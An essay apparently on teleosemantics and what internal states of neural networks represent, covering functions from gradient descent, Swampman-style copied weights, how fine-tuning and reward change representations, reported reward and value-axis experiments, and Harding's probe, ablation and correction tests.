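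This argument is incomplete, because reducing a quantity is not enough to give something a function. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley reduces its height, but its position has no function. The better argument is that the connection from the satisfaction direction has its present strength because of its effect on the network's predictions. This resembles the explanation that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

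Natural selection and gradient descent still differ in timing. Hearts exist because of what earlier hearts did, while a gradient measures what a slightly different weight would do, before the network has that weight. But training takes many small steps, and at each one the gradient depends on how the current weights have just performed. A connection that made predictions worse would soon shrink, so a connection that survives training seems to do so because of its effects.

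Whether this is enough depends on the definition of function. Neander's 1991 definition for physiology requires that a trait helped ancestors to reproduce and that natural selection favoured the genes for it as a result. Neither the parts of a neural network nor anything a person has learned meets this definition. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore allow other processes to give things functions. Williams draws on Shea's list of three: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to a system's own survival. Gradient descent is a form of learning from feedback, and Shea's definition doesn't require a population.

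Justin Garson's definition is harder to satisfy. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) drops the requirement of reproduction. A trait need only help its bearer persist when others don't, but the bearer must still belong to a population. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) adds that the members of a population must affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. One network being trained by itself is not a population in this sense. Engineers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, but that would not explain why the one they keep has a satisfaction direction if all of them have one.

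The population might instead be inside the network. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), a large network's random starting weights contain many different patterns, and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) interprets training the same way and notes that a child's brain also grows more connections than it keeps.

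The formula for Δw suggests that such patterns affect each other's chances. Suppose that another direction has already raised p to 0.9 for customers who are about to send thanks. One of these chats then changes a new connection by 0.1η instead of 0.5η. A direction that becomes useful early therefore reduces the changes that would strengthen others. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so connections that don't help to reduce the loss fade away. This comes close to Garson's definition, but it requires treating connections as individuals that persist or disappear, when mostly their strengths change.

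In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection doesn't need a population. Arthur adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, using a lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to spell out a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order. The process builds on its earlier successes even though there is only one lock.

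Arthur defines cumulative selection by three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as those just before it. Arthur says training meets the first condition because each step uses a random sample of the data, and the second because the weights change quickly when they are far from their best values and slowly when they are close. A low learning rate meets the third. Arthur admits that the changes are not completely random, but compares them with the work of animal breeders, who also control variation.

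These conditions don't fit the idea of a function very well. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so without weight decay it never changes. It outlasts every other weight but has no function. And if engineers used all the data at every step, there would be no random sampling and so no cumulative selection, but it is hard to believe that the satisfaction direction would then lose its content. Function depends on the connection lasting because of what it does, which is part of Garson's definition but not of Arthur's.

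| Definition | What it requires | Does gradient descent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander (1991) | The trait helped ancestors to reproduce, so natural selection favoured its genes | No |
| Garson | The trait's activity helped its bearer to persist or reproduce within a population | Only if parts of the network count as a population |
| Arthur | Random variation, differences in persistence, and continuity between states | Yes, if guided variation counts as random |
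| Shea | Natural selection, feedback or a contribution to survival stabilised what the system does | Yes, as learning from feedback |

A different approach, which Millikan allows for new things, is to derive a network's functions from those of the mechanism that produced it. Engineers use gradient descent to lower a loss, so the weights it produces could have the function of lowering that loss, even though nobody planned a satisfaction direction. Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the chain further back: gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. This approach relies on the engineers' intentions, so it can't explain how meaning first arose, but someone who only wants to know what a network's states mean can take those intentions for granted.

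### Swampman and copied weights

If content depends on history, two things that are identical now can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 by imagining that particles in a swamp collide and, by chance, form an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy just as Davidson would. But neither evolution nor learning produced its brain, so on the usual versions of teleosemantics none of its states has a function, and it has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), call this kind of result arguably bad, and many philosophers would criticize it more strongly.

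The counterpart for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of the customer network. If the network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, a match is as likely as guessing 16 billion coin tosses correctly. The accidental network would give the same output for every chat, a probe trained on the original would work equally well on it, and steering would have the same effects. But according to teleosemantics, a high value along its satisfaction direction would not mean "satisfied" or anything else.

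An ordinary copy of the customer network, by contrast, inherits the original's functions. When the company copies the file to another server, the new weights have their values because the old ones did, and the old ones have theirs because of training. Similarly, a frog gets its genes from its parents and not directly from natural selection. The copy's satisfaction direction therefore means whatever the original's does. A network that the company retrains from scratch has its own training history, even if it ends up with the same weights.

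Nobody can tell from the weights in a file whether they were copied from a trained network or arose by accident, or what data and loss produced them. Critics of teleosemantics object that an animal's evolutionary past is mostly unknown, so the contents of its representations would be mostly unknown too. This is less of a problem for networks, at least when their developers keep records of the training.

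Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies to Swampman. The first, from Millikan and Neander, is that the intuition that its thoughts have content is false. Swampman's eyes seem to be for seeing, because in real life nothing so intricate comes about by accident, but they aren't for anything. We might be making the same mistake about its thoughts. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could easily have imagined water made of something else, but they would have been wrong to think it possible.

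Papineau replies that the intuition may be true but doesn't matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Demski is mostly satisfied with this sort of answer, since Swampman requires a miracle that is irrelevant to AI safety. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. If a Swampman could have thoughts without any history, it seems that having thoughts can't simply consist in having the right history. Some critics also argue that there are real cases like Swampman.

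Very small networks could provide such cases. A network with four weights, each with 16 possible values, has 65,536 possible settings. A script that generated a million of these networks at random would produce about 15 exact duplicates of any trained one. Papineau could answer that a network with four weights is too simple to represent anything, but his reply would then depend on a claim about complexity as well as on the fact that Swampman isn't real.

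### Optimisation without a history

Demski, who holds that a thing means what something has optimised it to reflect, distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimiser, such as evolution or gradient descent, produced it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimised, because we can predict its movements very well by assuming that it is trying to get home. The same is true of the accidental network, because assuming that it tracks customers' satisfaction lets us predict its outputs just as well as we can predict the trained network's.

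However, the structural sense counts too many things as meaningful. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas must at some moment form the pattern "1+1=2". Assuming that the gas expresses a truth about arithmetic works badly for gas in general but very well for that patch at that moment, so on the structural view the pattern would mean something. Demski treats this as a choice between two useful notions instead of looking for the correct one. James Diacoumis, a commenter on the post, suggests distinguishing Swampman from the gas because Swampman has a complete system of producers and consumers, while the gas has neither. This would also give content to the accidental network, but it relies on causal roles again, which brings back the difficulties of deciding what counts as an error.

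Demski also suggests that Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire a meaning. As Swampman looks around, its brain would start to correct its thoughts to fit its surroundings, which would give them a history. The accidental network can't do this as long as its weights stay fixed. It would need some training, though even a short period in which no weight had to change might count.

Some philosophers have tried to define function without history. Timothy Schroeder says a state has the function of matching something if a system regulates it towards a match, as the body regulates its temperature. Bence Nanay says a state that guides action has the function of carrying some information if carrying it would help the organism survive and reproduce. Both theories allow Swampman to have thoughts.

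Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that ahistorical theories must either make content too fragile or bring history back in. Each theory relies on a disposition, a tendency to do something in certain conditions, and if actual circumstances count, states lose their content too easily. Schroeder's theory requires that the visual system would correct a state that didn't match the scene, which it wouldn't do in someone wearing a blindfold, even though that person can still have visual hallucinations. Nanay's requires that accurate information would help the animal to breed, which it wouldn't if the animal had no possible mates left, though the animal would still act on what it perceives.

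The natural reply is that the disposition is still there but something is blocking it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in normal conditions. Hundertmark asks what makes conditions normal for a visual system. The obvious answer is that the eyes, nerves and surroundings are as they were designed to be. In an organism, that design comes from natural selection, so the theory depends on history after all.

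The same dilemma arises for networks. Suppose a high value along the direction means "satisfied" if carrying that information would lower the network's loss. Once the company deploys the network and stops calculating a loss, there is no loss to lower, so the direction would mean nothing. One could instead say that the information would lower the loss in normal conditions, with ordinary support chats and the usual loss. But these conditions are normal only because the network was trained in them.

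Hundertmark considers a few replies. A defender could accept that contents come and go with circumstances, or define normal conditions without mentioning history. Hundertmark thinks the most promising reply is to look at what states of the same type generally do, so that a healthy visual system sets the standard for a damaged one. But then it is hard to see how a one-off like Swampman could have any content.

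Another option for a network is to let its present users decide which conditions are normal. If the company uses the satisfaction direction to find unhappy customers, then the chats it now receives are the normal conditions, and a high value on a polite complaint is an error. This account needs no history, so it would also apply to the accidental network. Its drawback is that the direction's content would depend on what the company wants from it, and could change without any change to the network.

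## What a training loss selects for, and what a new loss changes

If training gives a network's states their functions, the meaning of those states depends on what the loss rewarded. Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious that any of its states are about customers or fires rather than about text. Most models then go through further training with a different loss, so a theory that bases content on training history has to explain how much of the old content survives.

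### Words and their neighbours

Fintan Mallory's application of teleosemantics to language models starts with Word2Vec, a small network that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It learns a list of numbers for each word, known as the word's embedding. In one version, training gives the network a word from a text and rewards it for assigning high probabilities to the words that appear nearby. The probability of finding word c near word w is

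p(c|w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

Here v_w is the embedding of w, u_c is a second list of numbers used for c when it is the neighbour, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum covers every possible neighbour k.

Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, "refund" with the list (0, 1) and "thanks" with (1, 0). If the embedding of "faulty" is (1, 2), "refund" scores 2 and "thanks" scores 1, so the probability of "refund" is e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73.

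Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's distinction between producers and consumers to this network. The consumer of an embedding is the step that computes the probabilities. With this embedding, that step does well only if "refund" makes up about 73% of the neighbours of "faulty", so on Millikan's theory the embedding means that it does. Mallory therefore holds that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. They can be wrong, for example about a rare word with few examples in the training data. But they aren't about faulty products, because the training didn't depend on any such products.

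*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly argues that the activations of pretrained large language models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which tokens tend to appear together. A high value along the customer network's satisfaction direction would then mean something like "thanks are likely to come next", and would be correct even when a dissatisfied customer thanks the company and leaves.

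Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. In the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, from April 2023, they relied on fine-tuning with human feedback and on models' ability to pick up tasks from a prompt. By June 2025, they also argued that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough, and the published version of February 2026 keeps this argument.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training must have selected it because carrying that information helped. A model like Othello-GPT predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board, and experiments on such models have found that the states encoding the board affect the predicted moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore tentatively suggest that predicting text can select for states that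 track whatever produced the text, which they think is most plausible in domains with strict rules.

Board games are a poor test of the disagreement, however. Each list of moves leads to exactly one board, so no game can distinguish a state that tracks the board from one that merely summarises the moves. Chats don't determine moods in this way, because two customers can type the same words in different moods. Still, a state that tracks the board explains why the model does well with so many different lists of moves, which is hard to explain with a catalogue of moves that occur together.

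### Ratings, beliefs and facts

Fine-tuning provides a more direct argument. Developers reward chatbots partly for accuracy. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, then it survives because of the information it carries about the world.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) takes the central question to be whether training can give a model functions directed at things in the world. Indirect contact is not in itself an obstacle, because people can talk about many things they know only through other people's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the examples of quarks and ancient cities, but they accept that a language model, unlike an animal, depends entirely on other people's words.

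But human raters can only reward what they believe to be accurate. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers and misjudge 50. They would reward a state that tracks the facts 950 times and one that tracks their beliefs all 1,000 times. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects representations towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. It also argues that understanding doesn't require representations directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that models are incompetent.

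This calculation assumes that the state's function is to earn reward. On Papineau's rule, the state's content depends on the purpose of the behaviour it produces. The state represents what the rater believes if that purpose is approval, but it represents a fact if the purpose is a true answer, in which case the 50 mistaken ratings are like a teacher's marking errors. A theory that derives a network's functions from its developers' intentions therefore supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, while one that derives them only from the reward supports their critics. The two sides seem to disagree more about where functions come from than about networks.

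Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that human ratings can't connect a model with the world at all. A frog whose fly detector works badly goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects them. A rater, by contrast, reads some text, compares it with her own beliefs, and sends back a number. The model has no contact of its own with the world and only borrows the rater's.

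Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, since it stops responding when the fly leaves. A model's states for the word "fire" have real fires in their causal ancestry, because people who had seen fires wrote the text, but no fire controls those states now.

The difference is real, but it's unclear why it should mean that the model's states lack content. A schoolchild's beliefs about Napoleon aren't coupled to Napoleon either, and the child may have learned them entirely from teachers who rewarded the right answers. Cojocariu could reply that the child already had concepts learned from experience, such as "hot" from getting burnt. But the argument would then rest on the claim that all content requires such experience, and teleosemantics was never committed to that claim.

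Some rewards don't depend on human opinion. For example, developers reward models for writing code that passes tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some of their states persist because they help the robot to change its surroundings. The company could similarly reward the customer network for predicting who will place another order, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

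Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that what a model represents might not match human concepts. The satisfaction direction could mean some mixture of mood, wording and likely next message that English has no word for, in which case neither "satisfied" nor "warmly worded" would be the right answer.

### When an old function lapses

Mexican cave fish begin to grow eyes as embryos, but the eyes then degenerate and skin covers them. Their ancestors lived in well-lit rivers, where natural selection favoured eyes for seeing. Biologists call the remnants vestigial, meaning that they have lost the function the ancestors' eyes had. If all past selection counted equally, the remnants would still have the function of seeing and would be failing at it.

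In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. On this view, the fish's eyes have no function, and a penguin's wings are for swimming. The theory doesn't specify how recent the selection has to be.

Applying it to a network requires some care, because a useful connection eventually stops changing. In the customer network, w is the weight from the satisfaction direction to the prediction of thanks. Averaged over the usual 1,000 chats, each step of training changes it by

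Δw = η(0.9 − σ(w)), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

The change reaches zero when w is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training still maintains the connection at this point, even though the weight has stopped changing. If something reduced w to 1, σ(w) would be 0.73 and the next steps would raise w again, at first by 0.17η. A connection that didn't affect the loss would stay wherever it was moved.

Suppose the company stops training the network on next messages and trains it only to find warmly worded chats for its advertising. The company adds a new output, connected to the satisfaction direction by its own weight, v. All 500 chats with a high value are warmly worded, including the 50 from polite complainers. Suppose the other 500 are curt. If v starts at 0, every chat strengthens the new connection, by 0.5η on average. This includes the polite complainers' chats, which had weakened the old connection.

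Meanwhile, nothing maintains the old connection, but it doesn't wither like the fish's eyes. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, both fairly ordinary, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million. After 10,000 steps, w would have lost about 1% of its strength. A high value would still make the network predict thanks almost exactly as before, yet on Godfrey-Smith's view the connection would eventually have no function.

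The theory needs a further rule for a network that is no longer being trained. If recent selection meant selection in the last month, every state of a deployed model would lose its content a month after training ended. It makes more sense to measure recency in training steps than in days, so that the network keeps the functions it had when training stopped. The old connection would then become vestigial only if training continued without selecting for it.

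### Slow switching

Two philosophy papers, Tyler Burge's *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) and Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), discuss a similar delay in the meanings of words. In the thought experiment, somebody moves a sleeping traveller from Earth to Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O. On the first morning, the traveller points at a glass of XYZ and says "that's water", which is false because the word still refers to H₂O. After years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, the traveller uses "water" to refer to XYZ, and the same sentence is true.

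The word doesn't change its reference on any particular day, and the traveller never notices a difference. Boghossian used the case to question whether people can know the contents of their own thoughts just by reflecting on them. The case also raises a problem for comparing networks. If a state changed its content in this way while the weights around it stayed the same, every measure of similarity between the old and new activations would give a perfect score.

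Cojocariu's example of settlers who take a language model to Mars is similar. The meanings of the settlers' words soon change, since "outside" is now a place without air and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until developers train it on text the settlers have written. On a teleosemantic theory, too, the move alone does not change what the model's representations mean, because a model with fixed weights is not undergoing selection. In a network, slow switching would require new training as well as new surroundings.

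### Where learning is heading

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Cameron Buckner argues that theories such as Dretske's, which look back at how a state was acquired, have trouble giving states definite contents while still allowing for mistakes. Buckner instead bases content on a system's ability to detect its own errors and learn from them, so a state represents what this learning would make it better at representing.

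For example, a toad that has eaten a bumblebee and been stung soon leaves bumblebees alone. It is becoming better at detecting food rather than small moving things, since a bumblebee is a small moving thing. This suggests that the internal state that makes it snap was already about food.

For a network, the gradient shows which way learning is heading. Let a be the value along the satisfaction direction, which training can also change through the earlier layers. Consider a polite complainer who is about to demand a refund, so that t is 0. With a = 1 and w = 2.2, the network gives thanks a probability of 0.9. The old loss then pushes the value by

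η(t − p)w = η(0 − 0.9) × 2.2 = −1.98η

The push is downwards, so the high value counts as an error in training. Under the new loss, this chat is a correct example of warm wording, so the push is upwards. It becomes positive as soon as v is above zero, which happens after a single step. Once v has also reached 2.2, the push is η(1 − 0.9) × 2.2 = +0.22η.

Buckner's theory therefore implies a much earlier change than the historical theories do. Suppose the network trains for 100,000 steps with the old loss and then only with the new one. Suppose also that, on a historical theory, the content depends on whichever loss produced most of the selection that counts.

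| What fixes the content | Steps with the new loss before the content changes |
|---|---|
| All past selection, counted equally | More than 100,000 |
| Selection in the last 1,000 steps | More than 500 |
| Where learning is heading | 1 or 2 |

Any number of steps would be as arbitrary as 1,000. Buckner's theory avoids having to choose one, but it is hard to apply to networks. It requires a system to detect its own errors, but a separate training program calculates a network's errors, using answers the network doesn't have. A deployed network's weights are also fixed, so its learning isn't heading anywhere. One could ask where learning would head if training resumed, but that depends on the loss, which the company may not have chosen yet.

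The theory also risks making meaning too easy to change. If engineers plan to switch losses on Friday, then on Thursday the network's actual future already includes learning about warm wording. It would be odd if the plan had changed what the direction means. The theory can avoid this by considering only what the present loss would teach, but then replacing one line of the training program could change a state's meaning while every weight stayed the same.

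### Keeping the old loss

The company could instead train with both losses at once. For the polite complainer, the two pushes add up to −1.76η, so training still corrects the high value as an error. It also still maintains the old connection. Under both Godfrey-Smith's theory and Buckner's, the direction then keeps its old content, though it may acquire new content too. Similarly, feathers probably helped to keep animals warm before any could fly, and they still keep birds warm.

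But this depends on the weight of each loss. If the new loss has ten times the weight, it contributes +2.2η and the total is +0.22η, so training raises the value for polite complainers even though the old loss still applies.

Keeping both losses also leaves two consumers that use the same state differently. Boghossian later gave an example of what can go wrong. Someone sees Pavarotti swimming in a lake in New Zealand, moves unknowingly to Twin Earth, and years later hears Pavarotti's double sing. They conclude that the singer they heard once swam in that lake. The reasoning seems good to them, but the name refers to a different man in each premise. A network could make the same mistake if it learned from its advertising task that a chat was good, and then predicted that the customer wouldn't want a refund.

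Developers often instead penalise a network for departing from its original outputs. This protects the old connection without correcting its errors. The original network gave the polite complainer a 0.9 probability of sending thanks, so a network that still does so incurs no penalty, and the push on the value is zero instead of −1.98η. The penalty would therefore not initially oppose any new loss that favours high values for these customers.

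### Rewards in a maze

Most fine-tuning changes many things at once, so it's hard to see what the reward itself does to a representation. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) tried to isolate the reward's effect by training language models to move around a maze of emoji with no emotional associations. At each step the model chose one of four directions. According to Han's summary of the paper, a ruler brought a positive reward, a card index brought a negative one, and a receipt was neutral. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, gives the rewards as +20, −10 and −0.1 per step.

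After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations for moves that ended on each kind of tile. To get a direction for reward, they subtracted the mean of the other two averages from the average for the rewarded tile, and they computed a direction for punishment the same way. The two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.85, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles.

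Part of this figure comes from the method. If the three averages were equally far apart, the subtraction alone would give −0.5. Han reports a better check, which subtracts only the neutral average from each of the others. Equally spaced averages would then give +0.5, but the directions still came out opposed.

The punishment direction raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility and aligned with the model's directions for negative emotions. Adding it to the activations outside the maze made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and keep going back over their reasoning. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. Position along this axis also differed between right and wrong answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even when the model was similarly confident in them. Han and colleagues call it a functional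 welfare axis, an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

They repeated the experiment with the emoji's rewards swapped, with different models and training algorithms, and with supervised examples instead of rewards, and mostly got the same results. They also added the directions from a maze-trained model to the activations of the same model before its maze training. The effects on behaviour were similar, even in models that had only been pretrained. However, the positions of the models without maze training along the axis did not track success in the maze.

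The reward therefore seems to have given an existing representation new causes while keeping its effects. This fits Dretske's account of recruitment better than ordinary pretraining does, because the state already indicated something before the new training put it to use. The axis could have come to mean "this move leads to a ruler", but then its values on maths answers would be irrelevant to its content, whereas "things are going well" fits both the maze and the maths.

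This conclusion is harder to defend on a strict modern-history theory. During the maze training, the loss depended only on moves in the maze, so after enough steps the axis's effects on refusals and self-descriptions would count as vestigial. But for some of the models, including Africa's, training changed only a small set of added weights and left the originals as they were. Removing the added weights would restore the old network exactly, so it seems wrong to say that the originals lost their function while the added weights were attached.

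The axis may take on its new causes only as a model learns the task, though Africa's figures cover just three models, too few to be sure. In a model with 14 billion weights, the cosine was +0.15 after 100 steps and −0.86 after 375. In a model with 4 billion, it reached only −0.54, hardly more negative than the method would produce from equally spaced averages. A model from another family never mastered the maze, and its cosine was +0.09.

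Han and colleagues ran all four of their steering tests outside the maze, so the tests don't show that a model uses the axis to choose its moves. Han also doubts that the trained models like the rewarded emoji in other settings. If the axis only responds to how a move turns out, the reward didn't select it for anything, and its new response to the emoji is a side effect of training.

### A favourite word

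Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) give more evidence about such side effects from a similar experiment in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash". They subtracted the average activation just before the text satisfied the rule from the average just after. In Qwen3-8B, values along the resulting direction tended to be higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it. Raising the value made the model reconsider less on maths problems and write fewer comments in its code.

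Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word when choosing from a list. Before this training, the preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials, which is close to chance. Afterwards, it had the highest value in 36.2%. In ten copies that learned to avoid a word instead, the share of trials in which that word had the lowest value rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

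The preference also affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they do when the value is artificially high. Other words didn't have this effect, and words the models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

Suppose a model becomes more confident in its code because it named a variable "accordion". If the direction still means "this is on the right track", its high value is a mistake, since the name has no bearing on whether the code works. If the new training has changed the direction's meaning to something like "this is what training rewards", the value may be correct.

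The evidence favours treating the higher value as a mistake. The new loss did not refer to the value axis, and when Jiang and colleagues used steering to raise an option's value in the user's list, the model did not choose it more often. So the higher value doesn't seem to have earned the reward, and if it didn't, training didn't select the direction for responding to the word. The test isn't decisive, because the steering was applied to the user's message, while the increase after training appeared in the model's own reply.

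In both experiments the loss applied to what the model wrote or did, and changed the axis indirectly. A loss could also apply to the axis itself. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* considers training a model so that its activations when it is failing resemble those when it is succeeding. This would raise its position along the welfare axis and might make it refuse fewer harmless requests. But the same axis tracks whether the model is succeeding, so the model could become worse at registering failure. Such a loss rewards a high value whether the task is going well or badly, so only another loss, such as one for getting the task right, would select for keeping the two cases distinct.

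## Testing a representation for information, use and error

A single account of content can combine correlation, causal role and training history, as Shea (2018) does in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On Shea's account, a state's content is the information it carries that helps explain the system's success at a task, provided that learning or natural selection has stabilised the system's performance of that task. The state's correlations supply the possible contents. Which of these is the actual content depends on how the system uses the state, and what counts as success depends on the system's history. Shea thinks this kind of account covers many, but not all, of the explanations in cognitive science that rely on representations.

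### Shea's combined account

The information has to be something the system can rely on in new cases. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who has fallen ill from green meat might also avoid leaves of that shade. If the leaves happen to contain a plant poison, the person avoids harm only by luck, because the poison has nothing to do with the bacteria on meat. Shea calls a correlation exploitable only if it holds for the same reason in the old cases and the new ones.

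The task also has to meet two conditions. The system must achieve the outcome robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances. And its past success, for example in learning from feedback, must help explain why it behaves this way now. (Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended.)

Shea illustrates the account with an imaginary machine that moves along a line until it reaches a charger. One internal value, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, with the charger's. The machine computes δ = t − r and sets its speed accordingly. If the charger is at 10 and the machine is at 3, δ is 7 and the machine moves forward, stopping when δ reaches 0. These correlations explain how the machine finds the charger, so r represents the machine's position and t represents the charger's. Suppose a fault adds 2 to r. The machine then stops at 8, short of the charger,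 because r misrepresents where the machine is.

The value r also correlates with activity in the machine's sensors. But that correlation helps to explain the machine's success only if we add that the sensors' activity correlates with the machine's position. Shea prefers the more direct explanation, so r represents the position and not the sensors' activity. This answers the distance problem well but leaves some ambiguity. The value t correlates equally well with "the charger" and "a place worth reaching", and Shea accepts that its content is indeterminate between the two.

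The most direct explanation of the customer network's success depends on its task. Information about the next message explains success at predicting that message more directly than information about satisfaction does. If the company had trained the network to predict customers' honest ratings of the service, there would be a much stronger case that the representation means "satisfied".

Shea's account also gives a less extreme answer about Swampman than most versions of teleosemantics. Suppose lightning creates two monkeys, one that grasps any grape it sees and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, nothing makes either monkey's reach a mistake, so Shea says neither monkey represents anything. But once the first monkey has fed itself by grasping grapes for a while, its reaching has a history of success, and its internal states begin to have content.

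### From criteria to experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for representation in language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding intends these conditions to be useful to defenders of both teleosemantics and conceptual-role semantics, and doesn't present them as a complete theory of representation.

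To apply the tests, a researcher chooses a layer of the network and a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a way of scoring the outputs.

Activations pass the test for information if a probe trained on them has an average loss below some threshold on new examples. A low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activations and the property. Harding also argues that success on new examples shows that the information is exploitable in Shea's sense. This seems too generous, because a probe could succeed on new chats by relying on two unrelated clues, as long as both were as common there as in the old chats.

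The test for use is an ablation, a change to the activation that makes the probe less certain. If g is the probe, h the activation, a(h) the activation after the change and H the entropy of the probe's answer, then the change must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

In the customer network, suppose the value along the satisfaction direction is either 1 (high) or −1 (low). At 1, the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the customer is satisfied, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Setting the value to 0 lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1 bit. If the network's output then gets worse, the network was using the information.

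To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the activation by changing it so that the probe's output moves towards the truth. If this improves the model's output, the original activation misrepresented the input. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation until part-of-speech probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT became more confident that the sentence was grammatical.

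The two interventions give different results for different customers. Suppose again that every satisfied customer sends thanks next and every dissatisfied one demands a refund, and that the weight from the direction to the prediction keeps its trained value of 2.2. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the message the customer sent.

| Customer with a high value | Loss with no change | Loss after ablation (value 0) | Loss after correction |
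|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, sends thanks | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.11 (nothing to correct) |
| Polite complainer, demands a refund | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 (value −1) |

Ablating the representation worsens the prediction for the satisfied customer, so the network was using the information about satisfaction. The high value for the polite complainer was an error, because correcting it improves the prediction.

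But ablation also improves the prediction for the polite complainer, because it removes misleading information. Harding defines use separately for each input, so by that definition the network doesn't use the information about satisfaction in this chat, even though that information made the prediction worse. It makes more sense to judge use by the average loss, which ablation raises from 0.33 to 0.69 over the usual 1,000 chats.

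### Controls and stand-in probes

An ablation can worsen a network's output by damaging information it wasn't meant to remove, because one activation carries information about many properties. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the change also damaged information about the sentence's structure, the preference may have disappeared because BERT could no longer identify the subject.

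Harding therefore adds a control. For every other property Y, a probe g_Y should give nearly the same answer before and after the change:

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

The quantity on the left, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. In the customer network, ablating the information about satisfaction should not affect a probe for urgency.

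Nobody can test every other property, but Harding recommends testing many of them, since probes take little compute to train. Harding also recommends keeping the change to the activation small and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Some properties may be so closely correlated that no change affects one without the other, and Harding suggests that there may then be no fact about which of them the activation represents. Satisfaction and warm wording are easier to separate because some people complain politely.

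Another difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. They contain no step that outputs a probability that the input has the property, so a researcher can't check directly whether an ablation has changed that probability. Harding instead uses a set of probes to stand in for the ways the later layers might read the property. An ablation has to make every probe's output less certain, and a correction has to move every probe's output towards the correct value.

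A single probe isn't enough because the later layers might read satisfaction from a different direction. Changing the activations only along the probe's direction would then barely affect the output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. A very powerful probe, however, might find information in a form that no later layer could read. Harding suggests allowing only the smallest linear probes that work, but says it's still an open problem which probes should stand in for the later layers.

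Existing methods meet these requirements only partly. One method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats this on what remains until linear probes fail. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, who developed the method, found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property. The method can also erase information about other properties whose directions overlap with the ones it removes.

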